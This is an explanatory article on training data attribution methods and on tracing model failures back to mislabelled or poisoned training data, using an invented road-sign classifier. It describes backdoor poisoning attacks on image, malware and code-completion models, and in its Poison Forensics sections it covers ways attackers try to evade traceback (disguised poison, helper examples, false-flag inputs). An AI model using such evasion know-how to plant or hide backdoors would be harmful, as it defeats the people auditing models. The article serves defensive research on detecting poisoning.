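# Tracing model failures to training data when several causes act at once

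## How a failure is traced back to training data

Training data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. *Traceprop* (2026) lists several uses, including debugging, data valuation, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning (making a finished model forget particular examples). In debugging, someone who has seen a model do something wrong runs a traceback, which is a search for the training examples responsible.

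In an invented example, a company trains a classifier to name road signs in photographs bought from two suppliers. Supplier A's annotators confused two signs and labelled a few hundred pictures of stop signs "speed limit". At supplier B, a malicious employee added a few dozen pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker on them, also labelled "speed limit". These stickered pictures are poisoned examples, which plant a backdoor, an association that makes the model give a chosen output when a trigger (here, the sticker) appears in the input. Some months after release, a customer sends in a photograph of a stop sign that the model classified as a speed limit sign.

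The misreading is the failure, a wrong or unwanted behaviour that someone has observed. The wrong labels and the stickered pictures are faults, defects in the training data that help cause a failure. The suppliers are sources. The customer's photograph is the query, the test example whose result the company wants to trace to its causes. A query can also be a measured behaviour, such as the error rate on all stop signs at night. At first the company sees only the failure. Finding the fault and blaming a source are separate tasks, because an honest supplier can pass on one bad batch among many good ones, and a single supplier can pass on several unrelated faults.

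Real datasets contain faults from many sources. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists measurement error, shifts in the kind of data collected, labelling mistakes by people and algorithms (even in well-known, carefully curated datasets), and poisoned data inserted by attackers.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The simplest way to find out how a training example affected a model is to remove it and retrain. Statisticians applied this reasoning to linear regression long before deep learning. A single outlier can pull a least-squares line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data, and refitting the line without each point in turn shows which point is responsible.

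Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples, each an input with its label. The parameters $\theta$ are the $p$ adjustable numbers inside the model. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

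Now drop one example $z$, train again, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. With $q$ for the query, the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta).$$

The value is positive if removing $z$ raises the query's loss, which means $z$ was helping, and negative if $z$ was doing harm.

Whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful depends on the label that the engineer attaches to the query, which need not be the true one. If the company measures the loss on the customer's photograph against the correct label, "stop", the examples responsible for the error are those whose removal lowers the loss. If it measures the loss against the model's actual answer, "speed limit", the responsible examples are those that supported this answer, and removing them raises the loss. Both choices are legitimate, but mixing them up reverses the ranking of examples.

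Leave-one-out retraining needs one full training run per example, so a dataset of 50,000 images requires 50,000 runs. Even with enough computing power, the effect of one example in a large dataset is often too small to distinguish from the noise between training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a correction for this problem.

### The influence function

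A technique from robust statistics estimates the effect of deleting $z$ without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The technique uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would shift if the weight of $z$ changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolates from that shift to deletion.

The derivation begins by giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

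$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

The original model corresponds to $\epsilon=0$, and setting $\epsilon=-\tfrac1n$ amounts to leaving $z$ out, because the extra term cancels $z$'s share of the average.

The next step is to find how far the parameters move. Two quantities do the work. The gradient $g_z=\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is a list of $p$ slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. The Hessian $H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is a $p\times p$ table of second derivatives and describes how sharply the average training loss curves around $\hat\theta$. At $\hat\theta$ the average loss is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero. The extra term tilts the surface by $\epsilon g_z$, and the minimum slides by some amount $\Delta$ until the curvature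 makes up for the tilt: $H\Delta+\epsilon g_z\approx 0$. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the shift per unit of weight,

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_z .$$

The last step carries the shift over to the query. Let $g_q=\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)$ be the gradient of the query's loss. By the chain rule, that loss changes at the rate

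$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\,g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z ,$$

where $\top$ turns the column $g_q$ into a row, so that the product is a single number. This is the influence of $z$ on $q$. Multiplying by $-\tfrac1n$ gives the predicted effect of removing $z$, namely $\frac1n g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$. A positive $\mathcal I(z,q)$ means that more weight on $z$ would raise the query's loss. Other methods flip this sign, so it pays to check the convention before reading a ranking.

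A one-parameter model shows how close the approximation can be. Suppose the model is the average of ten numbers, nine zeros and one 10, with loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. Then $\hat\theta=1$, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient at the outlier is $1-10=-9$. The influence function estimates that removing the outlier shifts the average by $-9/10=-0.9$, while the true shift is $-1$. The estimate is slightly too small in magnitude because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in the outlier's weight to removing it entirely.

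Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. If $g_z$ points in a direction in which the rest of the data barely constrain the model, then $z$ can move the parameters a long way. They showed why this term matters using a model that told 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 seemed to hurt. When $H^{-1}$ was included, many of the harmful images turned out to be 7s.

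Koh and Liang also compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining. They took a digit that a ten-class logistic regression had misclassified and, for each of the 500 training examples with the largest scores, retrained the model without that example. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a small convolutional network, they tested only the top 100 examples and continued training from the existing parameters.

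Logistic regression fits the theory, which assumes that the loss surface has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Their Hessian can have directions of negative curvature, in which case its inverse is meaningless or does not exist. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace $H$ with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant $\lambda$ along its diagonal (damping). The scores can still differ from true leave-one-out effects because of non-convexity, random initialisation and the optimiser's path. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that influence functions in deep networks approximate a different quantity, a version of leave-one-out with a constraint on the model's predictions.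 That quantity can still help an engineer, but it does not predict what deletion and retraining would do.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters. In practice, software approximates the vector $H^{-1}g_q$ once for each query, without forming the Hessian, and then multiplies it with the gradient of every training example, which still requires going through the whole training set. According to *Traceprop*, existing tools need one or two extra passes over the data before they can answer any query, and these often take more compute than the fine-tuning run under study. The paper proposes saving compressed gradients during training instead.

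### Following the training run

TracIn, short for tracing gradient descent, replaces the imagined deletion with a record of what happened. An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent takes one example or a small batch at a time and moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. Each such step also moves the query's loss a little. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the ideal score of $z$ as the total reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z$. When the optimiser uses one example per step, these scores add up, over the whole training set, to exactly the drop in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Because the steps are small, a product of gradients approximates each reduction, and the score becomes

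$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t\,:\,z\text{ used at step }t}\eta_t\ \nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the step size. Examples with positive scores are proponents, since they lowered the query's loss, and examples with negative scores are opponents. On MNIST the approximate and the actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

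Replaying every step is impractical, so in practice the method sums over a handful of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that engineers save during training anyway. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint revealed a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one revealed mislabelled trucks. An engineer who relies on a single checkpoint may therefore miss some faults.

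TracIn and leave-one-out can give different results for good reason. If supplier B delivered the same poisoned picture twice, deleting either copy would probably change nothing, so leave-one-out would find neither responsible. TracIn would assign influence to both, because both changed the model during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that TracIn needs no matrix inversion, but that using only selected checkpoints may reduce its accuracy. Deng and colleagues add that gradient tracing often performs worse than other methods in quantitative tests, and that its derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which few builders of large generative models use. In 2019, Hara and colleagues began a related line of work that carries the effect of omitting one example forward through every later training step, and so estimates the leave-one-out result for one particular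 training run.

### Retraining on many subsets

With enough computing power, an engineer can learn the effect of data by experiment. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, do this through regression. The engineer draws many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. A linear regression then predicts the output from a list of zeros and ones that marks which examples were in the subset. The coefficient of an example is its attribution score, and a penalty on large coefficients sets most of them to zero. A datamodel averages an example's effect over many subsets, whereas leave-one-out measures it only against the full dataset. The method requires a great many training runs, and the linear form can be wrong because it can't capture examples that matter only in combination.

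The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In machine learning the players are training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, together the dataset $D$, and the payoff $U(S)$ is a measure of how well a model does after training on a subset $S$. It may be accuracy on a test set, or for a traceback the model's success on the query. Put in words, the Shapley value of an example is the average change in payoff when it joins a group of other examples, with every group size counting equally and every group of a given size counting equally. As a formula:

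$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{z_i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big[U(S\cup\{z_i\})-U(S)\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is the contribution of $z_i$ to the group $S$. The binomial coefficient is the number of groups of the same size as $S$, and dividing by it and by $n$ gives the average.

The same arithmetic works for whole suppliers. Suppose a model trained on supplier A's pictures alone scores 60 points above chance, one trained on supplier B's alone scores 50, and one trained on both scores 80. Supplier A adds 60 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45. Supplier B adds 50 or 20, so its value is 35. The two values sum to 80, the whole payoff. Leave-one-out would give A 30 points and B 20, leaving 30 unassigned.

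The Shapley value is the only way to divide the payoff that meets four conditions. The values sum to the total payoff, an example that never changes the payoff gets zero, two examples that contribute equally to every group get the same value, and an example's value for the sum of two payoffs is the sum of its values for each. Computing Shapley values exactly requires training a model on each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ examples, so researchers estimate them by sampling. A standard procedure shuffles the examples, adds them one at a time, records how much each addition changes the payoff, and averages each example's changes over many shuffles.

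Sampling is still impractical for the largest models. Deng and colleagues conclude that most Shapley methods do not apply directly to generative AI at the level of single examples, and see more promise in using them for coarser units, such as data domains or copyright owners. For single examples in large models, they find that researchers have converged on influence functions, and reduce the computation by compressing the gradients through projection and approximating the Hessian with smaller factors. One such system has traced the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter language model through more than 160 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text. They say it remains unclear whether the scores still approximate leave-one-out after so much simplification.

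### From scores to a repair

Whatever the method, the company usually scores every training picture against the customer's photograph and sorts the list with the strongest suspects first. Someone inspects the top of the list, corrects the wrong labels and deletes the pictures that look like poison. Then the company retrains the model and tests it on the photograph again. If the model now labels the stop sign correctly, the company has found at least enough of the cause to repair this failure.

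The engineer has to decide how many examples to remove from the top of the list, either by choosing a fixed number or by removing every example whose score passes a threshold. Thresholds can fail when the scores are noisy, as Deng and colleagues point out, and a fixed number may remove examples that were useful together. Both rules rely on the scores of individual examples, which may not add up to the effect of removing them all.

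When engineers suspect that labels are bad but have no specific failure to trace, they often rank training examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled image tends to score high because little else in the dataset supports its label, so the model has to learn the label from that image alone. Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing the labels of 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. This cut test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. Their method, TracIn, placed more than 80% of the altered images in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and a third method each placed less than half there. Correcting the images TracIn found also raised accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found.

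These are good results, but for a narrower task than tracing a failure to its causes. The experiment contained only one kind of fault, and the ranking was not based on any particular failure. Deng and colleagues therefore question how much we can learn about attribution methods in general from their ability to detect mislabelled data. When engineers have a set of failures, such as toxic or unsafe outputs, they can score the training data against that set and remove the examples that contributed most.

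Inspecting examples by eye also has limits, because an influential example may look unrelated to the failure. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Park and colleagues traced facts in a language model. When they retrained the model without the examples that an attribution method ranked highest, it lost more accuracy than when they retrained it without the examples that stated the facts. Someone reading the highest-ranked examples might well have dismissed them as irrelevant. A high rank also reflects only past influence, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples with the most influence on a model so far need not be the ones to train it on next. The evidence that matters for a repair is therefore how the retrained model behaves on the query.

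## What a traceback that looks for one cause assumes

Suppose the stop sign in the customer's photograph has a yellow sticker on it. Supplier B's backdoor could explain the error, but so could supplier A's wrong labels. Ranking the training pictures against this photograph is a sound way to find the cause if four things are true:

- The photograph stands for the whole failure.
- A small set of training pictures explains it.
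- Those pictures all belong to one fault.
- Every other picture is innocent.

Together these make up the single-cause assumption. Researchers rarely state it in full and mostly adopt it through practical decisions, such as which query to use or what counts as a correct answer on a benchmark.

### One query stands for the failure

An influence calculation needs a single number to represent the model's behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines that number as a function $\phi(\theta)$ of the model's parameters and gives as an example the sum of the losses over a set of $m$ test examples:

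$$\phi(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(q_i,\theta).$$

The company could put every misread stop sign into this sum. A training picture's influence on $\phi$ would then be the total of its influences on the separate photographs, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If wrong labels caused 97 of the misreadings and stickers caused 3, the ranking would mostly reflect the wrong labels.

Methods for tracing attacks tend to start from a single event. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) looks for the data owners who supplied poisoned examples to a jointly trained model. It starts from one misclassification and reports that earlier traceback work did the same. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) also needs only one affected test image, and presents this as an advantage because an investigator may not have a second.

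Their method computes an influence score for each training image's effect on the affected image. It then relabels the affected image at random, or blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the scores again. The scores of poisoned training images fall under all the changes, while those of clean images mostly stay near zero or move without a clear pattern. The method flags a training image if its score falls past a threshold under nearly all the changes. This identifies the images that support one wrong answer to one picture. If the same model also has a fault that makes it misread yield signs, the method will not reveal it.

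### A small set of examples explains it

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) use the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific behaviours of a model come from specific training examples. They point out that this belief tacitly assumes the responsible set of examples is small compared with the whole training corpus. If the set were large, a ranked list would be of little use, since nobody can inspect half a corpus.

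In *STRIDE* (2026) the assumption is part of the mathematics. Like datamodels, the method learns from many subsets of the training data. It perturbs $K$ subsets of the $n$ examples, records how the model's response to the query changes, and solves

$$y=Mw,$$

where $y$ lists the observed changes, $M$ marks which examples were in each subset, and $w$ lists the unknown influences. With far fewer subsets than examples, infinitely many lists $w$ fit the observations. The problem becomes solvable if nearly all the influences are close to zero, which is the principle behind compressive sensing, a technique for recovering a long signal from a few measurements. *STRIDE* also assumes that influences add up, and reports that on several datasets most of the influence did sit with a small fraction of the examples.

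Other evidence is more mixed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped the requirement that the set be small and measured how densely the training data surround each test question, using numerical representations that place similar passages close together. They fine-tuned a language model on exam questions, adding paraphrases of 1,000 questions from the test. Accuracy on those questions rose, and rose further when they also added exact copies, so a handful of examples clearly mattered here. The results were less clear for a model's original training corpus of about 3.5 billion text segments. The model predicted texts in denser regions slightly better when they estimated density from a text's nearest neighbours, but the relationship reversed when they estimated it from a random sample of the corpus. Close matches seem to be only a small part of what makes a text easy for such a model to predict.

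*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on small language models and deliberately chose phenomena that plausibly depend on specific training examples. Even in these favorable cases, interactions across examples played a considerable role. The models all shared one architecture and were each trained only once, so the finding may not carry over to larger systems.

Even when the responsible set is small, finding part of it may not be enough. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Goel and colleagues on BadNet, a simple backdoor attack that adds a patch to some training images and changes their labels. The backdoor remained after they removed a random half of the poisoned images and retrained, but not after they removed all of them.

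### The set belongs to one fault, and the rest is innocent

Most tests of traceback plant a single fault in each model. Li and colleagues used three poisoning attacks but tested them separately. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, they poisoned 125 or 350, depending on the attack. Their method returns one set of suspect training examples. Because each model has only one fault, a method can do well on these tests even if it can't tell faults apart.

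*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes the single-cause assumption in full. One of its tasks mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. A method ranks this training data against queries drawn from the same unsafe datasets, and the benchmark checks how many of the unsafe examples are at the top. Jiao and colleagues confirmed that adding the unsafe examples made models behave less safely, so the set as a whole contributed to the failure. The answer key, however, labels each example by the dataset it came from, so it counts every unsafe example as a cause of the failure and none of the others.

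They also made a harder version, in which the harmless data include safe replies to toxic requests. These replies look much like the unsafe examples, but developers use them to make a model safer. Attribution methods did substantially worse on this version. A company that deleted the examples these methods ranked highest might remove some that were making its model safer.

Rose and colleagues state the assumption of innocence outright. Their method compares gradients, and it relies on the gradients of clean examples not being close enough to the attack's direction to lower the loss on the attacked input. They call this assumption exceedingly general, and it probably holds for a well-curated dataset with one attacker. But supplier A's mislabelled stop signs would have gradients in that direction too, because they also teach the model to answer "speed limit". The method could then identify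 a careless annotator as an attacker.

A few researchers have studied more than one fault per model. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace malicious suggestions from code-completion models. Their tool, CodeTracer, starts from one reported suggestion. A language model writes a structured description of its security flaw, the tool retrieves the 500 most similar files from the fine-tuning data, and the language model judges whether each file shows the same unsafe behaviour.

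Gao and colleagues report that CodeTracer found the responsible files in two experiments, one where several attacks contributed to the same malicious suggestion and one where only one of the four attacks in the training data was to blame. This is direct evidence that a traceback can handle several attacks at once. But CodeTracer only classifies each file as responsible or not, so when several attacks are to blame, it puts all their files into one set without identifying which attack each file belonged to. Gao and colleagues also assume that the reported event came from a backdoor and not from some other weakness in the data.

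### How Poison Forensics works

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of tracing a poisoning attack from a misclassified input to the training data behind it, and proposes what it describes as the first accurate solution. Its tool is a detailed example of how the single-cause assumption affects a method.

A backdoor usually needs many poisoned examples, each of which contributes little. Shan and colleagues therefore examine groups of examples, ruling out clean groups until only the poison remains. Their tool needs the model $F$, its training data $D$, the misclassified input $x_a$, and the label $y_a$ that the model gave it. It does not require information about the type of attack, but it assumes that attackers control at most half of the data. The search has five steps.

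1. **Map the examples.** For each training example $x$, the tool computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x),\text{NULL})$. Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model's last layer, and NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability. The gradient estimates how the weights would change if the model forgot $x$.
2. **Split them.** K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
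3. **Unlearn a cluster.** Retraining without a cluster $D_1$ would take too long. The tool fine-tunes the model to give the NULL answer on $D_1$ and the usual answers on everything else, and the result is a new model $F^-$.
4. **Clear it or keep it.** The tool compares the two models' losses on the misclassified input, measured against the wrong label $y_a$. A low loss means that the failure is still there. The tool clears the cluster if
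$$\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)\le \ell(F(x_a),y_a),$$
that is, if the model makes the same mistake at least as confidently after unlearning the cluster.
5. **Repeat.** The tool splits the examples it has not cleared and tests them again. When it can neither split nor clear any more, it declares the remaining examples responsible.

On a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNet backdoor, the average loss was 0.09 before any unlearning. It fell to 0.02 after the tool unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one. The model's confidence in the wrong answer was therefore about 91% at the start, about 98% after the innocent cluster was unlearned, and about 0.1% after the poisoned one was. This gap is wide enough that a simple comparison of losses can tell the two clusters apart.

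### How well it finds a single attack

Shan and colleagues tested the tool on six attacks. In three, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples: BadNet, Trojan (which optimises the trigger for the model) and Physical Backdoor (in which the trigger is a real pair of glasses in photographs of faces). In the other three, the attacker alters only the examples and leaves their labels correct. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew do this to images, and Malware Backdoor does it to descriptions of software. The researchers traced 1,000 misclassifications for each combination of attack and dataset. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the tool found.

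| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical Backdoor | Wenger Face | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
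| Malware Backdoor | EMBER | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The tool's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8% throughout. Influence functions scored less than 69% on both measures for BadNet on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the tool took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, while the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four.

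The researchers also adapted two existing backdoor defences for traceback. Both did well against BadNet and Trojan, but one of them, Neural Cleanse, found none of the poison behind the glasses attack or the malware attack.

The poisoned examples that the tool missed seem to have contributed little to the glasses attack. When Shan and colleagues removed only those examples and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random.

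Attackers who knew about the tool tried to defeat it by disguising poison as clean data or by filling the space between the two with harmless "helper" examples. Their attacks generally stopped working before the traceback did. With 10,000 helper examples, the Trojan attack's success rate dropped from 99.8% to 21%, while the tool's precision was still 94.1%.

The tool has done much worse on code-completion models. When Gao and colleagues used it as a baseline, it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned examples, depending on the attack and the type of security flaw, while CodeTracer missed at most 3%. They explain that clustering fails here because attackers design poisoned code to look benign.

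### Two attacks in one input

Shan and colleagues list "multiple, independent poisoning attacks on the same model" as a non-goal. In that case, they write, the system "focuses on identifying the poison data that caused the observed misclassification event", so it should leave out poison from unrelated attacks. This is a reasonable aim for an investigator with one incident to explain, but it does not settle what the system should do when two attacks both contributed to that incident.

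One experiment comes close to this case. An attacker plants two triggers, both tied to the same wrong label, and then puts both into a single input. In the road-sign example, this would be a stop sign with a yellow sticker and a blue dot, where either mark alone makes the model answer "speed limit". The tool identified the poisoned data with more than 98.4% precision and recall. However, the poison from the two attacks appeared in the same region of the gradient map, and the tool treated it as one cluster, so it could not separate one attack's poison from the other's.

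The first step of the algorithm helps to explain this. For an ordinary last layer, the gradient with respect to its weights works out as

$$\Big(p(x)-\tfrac1C\Big)\,h(x)^{\top},$$

where $p(x)$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to the $C$ classes, $\tfrac1C$ stands for equal probabilities, and $h(x)$ lists the features that reach the last layer. If the model classifies two poisoned pictures as "speed limit" with equal confidence, the part in brackets is the same for both, whichever trigger they carry. Only the features can separate them. Clean pictures of speed limit signs share the bracketed part too, so the features also have to separate the poison from the clean data.

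Grouping the attacks together doesn't affect the repair, since the company wants to delete all the poison anyway, but it makes blame harder to assign. If the stickers came from one supplier and the dots from another, the company has a single set of bad pictures and needs delivery records to tell which supplier sent each one.

Shan and colleagues also altered the poisoned examples of a single attack to try to split them into two clusters. With Trojan, the distance between the two centres grew from 2.2 to about 25 and then stopped growing, and precision and recall stayed around 97%. By comparison, the poison in the unaltered attack lay about 434 from the clean data. Examples with the same trigger and target label evidently tend to stay together. This doesn't show whether examples with wrong labels and examples with a backdoor would too, because the model need not represent the two kinds similarly.

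### Could the tool clear a guilty cluster?

The following argument applies the published clearing rule to the case where two attacks land in separate clusters. It is a deduction from the rule, since the experiments by Shan and colleagues never produced this case.

Suppose the customer's photograph shows both the stickers and the dots, and either alone is enough to cause the error, a case called redundancy. If the company retrains without the stickered pictures, the dots still produce the answer "speed limit", so the loss stays low and the rule clears the stickers. Retraining without the dotted pictures clears the dots in the same way, because the stickers still produce that answer. Changing the order of the tests doesn't help, because the tool makes every comparison on the full training set and puts a cleared cluster back before testing the next one. The tool could therefore miss both attackers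 and keep searching among harmless pictures.

Shan and colleagues support their rule with a theorem, but it does not cover this case. The theorem treats the training data as a mixture with a clean share $\alpha$ and a poisoned share $1-\alpha$. After the removal of a cluster, the clean share is $\alpha^-$. Write $L_p$ for the average loss on poisoned test inputs, again measured against the attacker's label. Since each model is the best possible one for its own mixture, it follows that

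$$(\alpha-\alpha^-)\big(L_p(F)-L_p(F^-)\big)\ge 0.$$

If removing the cluster lowers the loss, the second bracket is positive. The clean share then cannot have risen, so the remaining data are at least as heavily poisoned as before, and it makes sense to keep searching there. But if the loss stays the same, the second bracket is zero and the inequality holds whatever the cluster contained. The rule still clears the cluster in that case, which the inequality does not justify.

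An attack that has a duplicate should produce ties. Rose and colleagues proved that if a single model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, then every mixture containing some of each has the same set of best models. Removing one of two identical poisoned datasets changes only the proportions of the mixture. They conclude that tracing by exact retraining fails catastrophically if an attacker copies the poison into as few as two owners' datasets.

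The tool itself may escape this trap because it does not really retrain. It teaches the model to be undecided about the cluster, which is a stronger intervention than deletion. Rose and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this procedure, for a trigger that never appears in clean data. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability $\mu$, and the tool unlearns a fraction $s$ of the poison, the probability becomes

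$$\mu+s\Big(\frac1C-\mu\Big).$$

With ten classes, $\mu=1$ and half of the poison unlearned, the probability falls to 0.55 and the loss rises from 0 to about 0.6. The rule would keep the responsible cluster even though an identical copy of the poison is still in the data. The formula describes copies of one attack, so it is less certain to apply to two different triggers in the same photograph.

### When the tool finds no poisoning

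A model can misread a sign without having been poisoned. It may make an ordinary error, or someone may have altered the input to fool it, which is called an evasion attack. Shan and colleagues use the first round of the search to recognise such events. They reason that an ordinary error depends on many details of the model, so unlearning any large part of the data should disturb the error. If the tool can rule out neither of the first two clusters, it classifies the event as non-poison and stops. They tested this on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary errors, with 100 events of each kind on each of five datasets, and the tool never mistook one for poisoning.

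The same test could give the wrong result for a failure with a mixed cause. Suppose the first split puts half of the poison into each cluster. By the formula above, unlearning either half raises the loss to about 0.6, so the tool can rule out neither cluster and reports that no poisoning occurred. The same would happen with a failure that needs two faults together if the split separated them, since removing either one would weaken the error. This too is a deduction, and no one has observed it. In a later round, failing to rule out either cluster would do no harm, because the tool would then label all the remaining data as responsible.

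An attacker could also mislead a traceback that relies on a single query. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone constructs a misclassified input so that the traceback blames an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data, but they leave how to do it to later work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in CodeTracer and assume that users report events honestly. Both groups recommend that a person review the case. Shan and colleagues add that nobody can assign blame without reliable records of where each training example came from.

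## How several causes combine in one failure

Two faults can be redundant, as with the sticker and the dot on one stop sign. They can also strengthen, offset, or hide each other, or make sound data look suspicious. Each combination leads to a different mistake in tracing, and a straight line fitted to six points is enough to show most of them.

Let $\phi(D)$ be some measured behaviour of a model trained on the dataset $D$, such as its loss on the query. Removing a set of examples $S$ and retraining changes that behaviour by

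$$\Delta(S)=\phi(D\setminus S)-\phi(D).$$

If $S$ has several members, $\Delta(S)$ is their group effect. For two faults $A$ and $B$, the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Amplification | $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$ point the same way, and $\Delta(A\cup B)$ is larger than their sum |
| Redundancy | Each fault is enough for the failure, so $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$ are close to zero but $\Delta(A\cup B)$ is large |
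| Cancellation | $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$ have opposite signs, and $\Delta(A\cup B)$ is small |
| Masking | An example in $B$ scores below the threshold for suspicion while $A$ is in the data, and above it once $A$ is gone |
| Swamping | A sound example scores above the threshold while $A$ is in the data, and below it once $A$ is gone |

Amplification, redundancy and cancellation are properties of the model, and an engineer can check for them by retraining. Masking and swamping depend on the score used to look for faults, so they may occur with one score and not another.

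### A line through six points

The model $y=bx$ is a straight line through the origin. Least squares gives it the slope $b=\sum xy/\sum x^2$. Four sound points, all at (1,1), give a slope of 1. Each row of the next table adds two faulty points to these four.

| Faulty points | Slope with both | Without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) and (2,0) | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1 |
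| (10,0) and (10,0) | 4/204 = 0.02 | 4/104 = 0.04 | 4/104 = 0.04 | 1 |
| (2,0) and (2,4) | 12/12 = 1 | 12/8 = 1.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1 |

With two faulty points at (2,0), deleting either one alone raises the slope by 0.17, so the two single effects sum to 0.33. Deleting both raises it by 0.67, twice that sum. This is amplification, and it happens because when only one point is deleted, the other still pulls the fitted line down.

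Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived a formula for this case. If a dataset for linear regression contains $c$ identical copies of a point, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h},$$

where $h$ is the leverage of the point, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself. In this model $h=x^2/\sum x^2$, which is 4/12 for a point at (2,0), and the formula gives 4, in agreement with the table (0.67 is four times 0.17). The ratio is always greater than $c$, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1.

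For the two copies at (10,0), the ratio is 52. Deleting one copy changes the slope by only 0.02, which most people would attribute to noise, while deleting both changes it by 0.98. Amplification is almost redundancy here, because a single point at (10,0) is enough to flatten the line.

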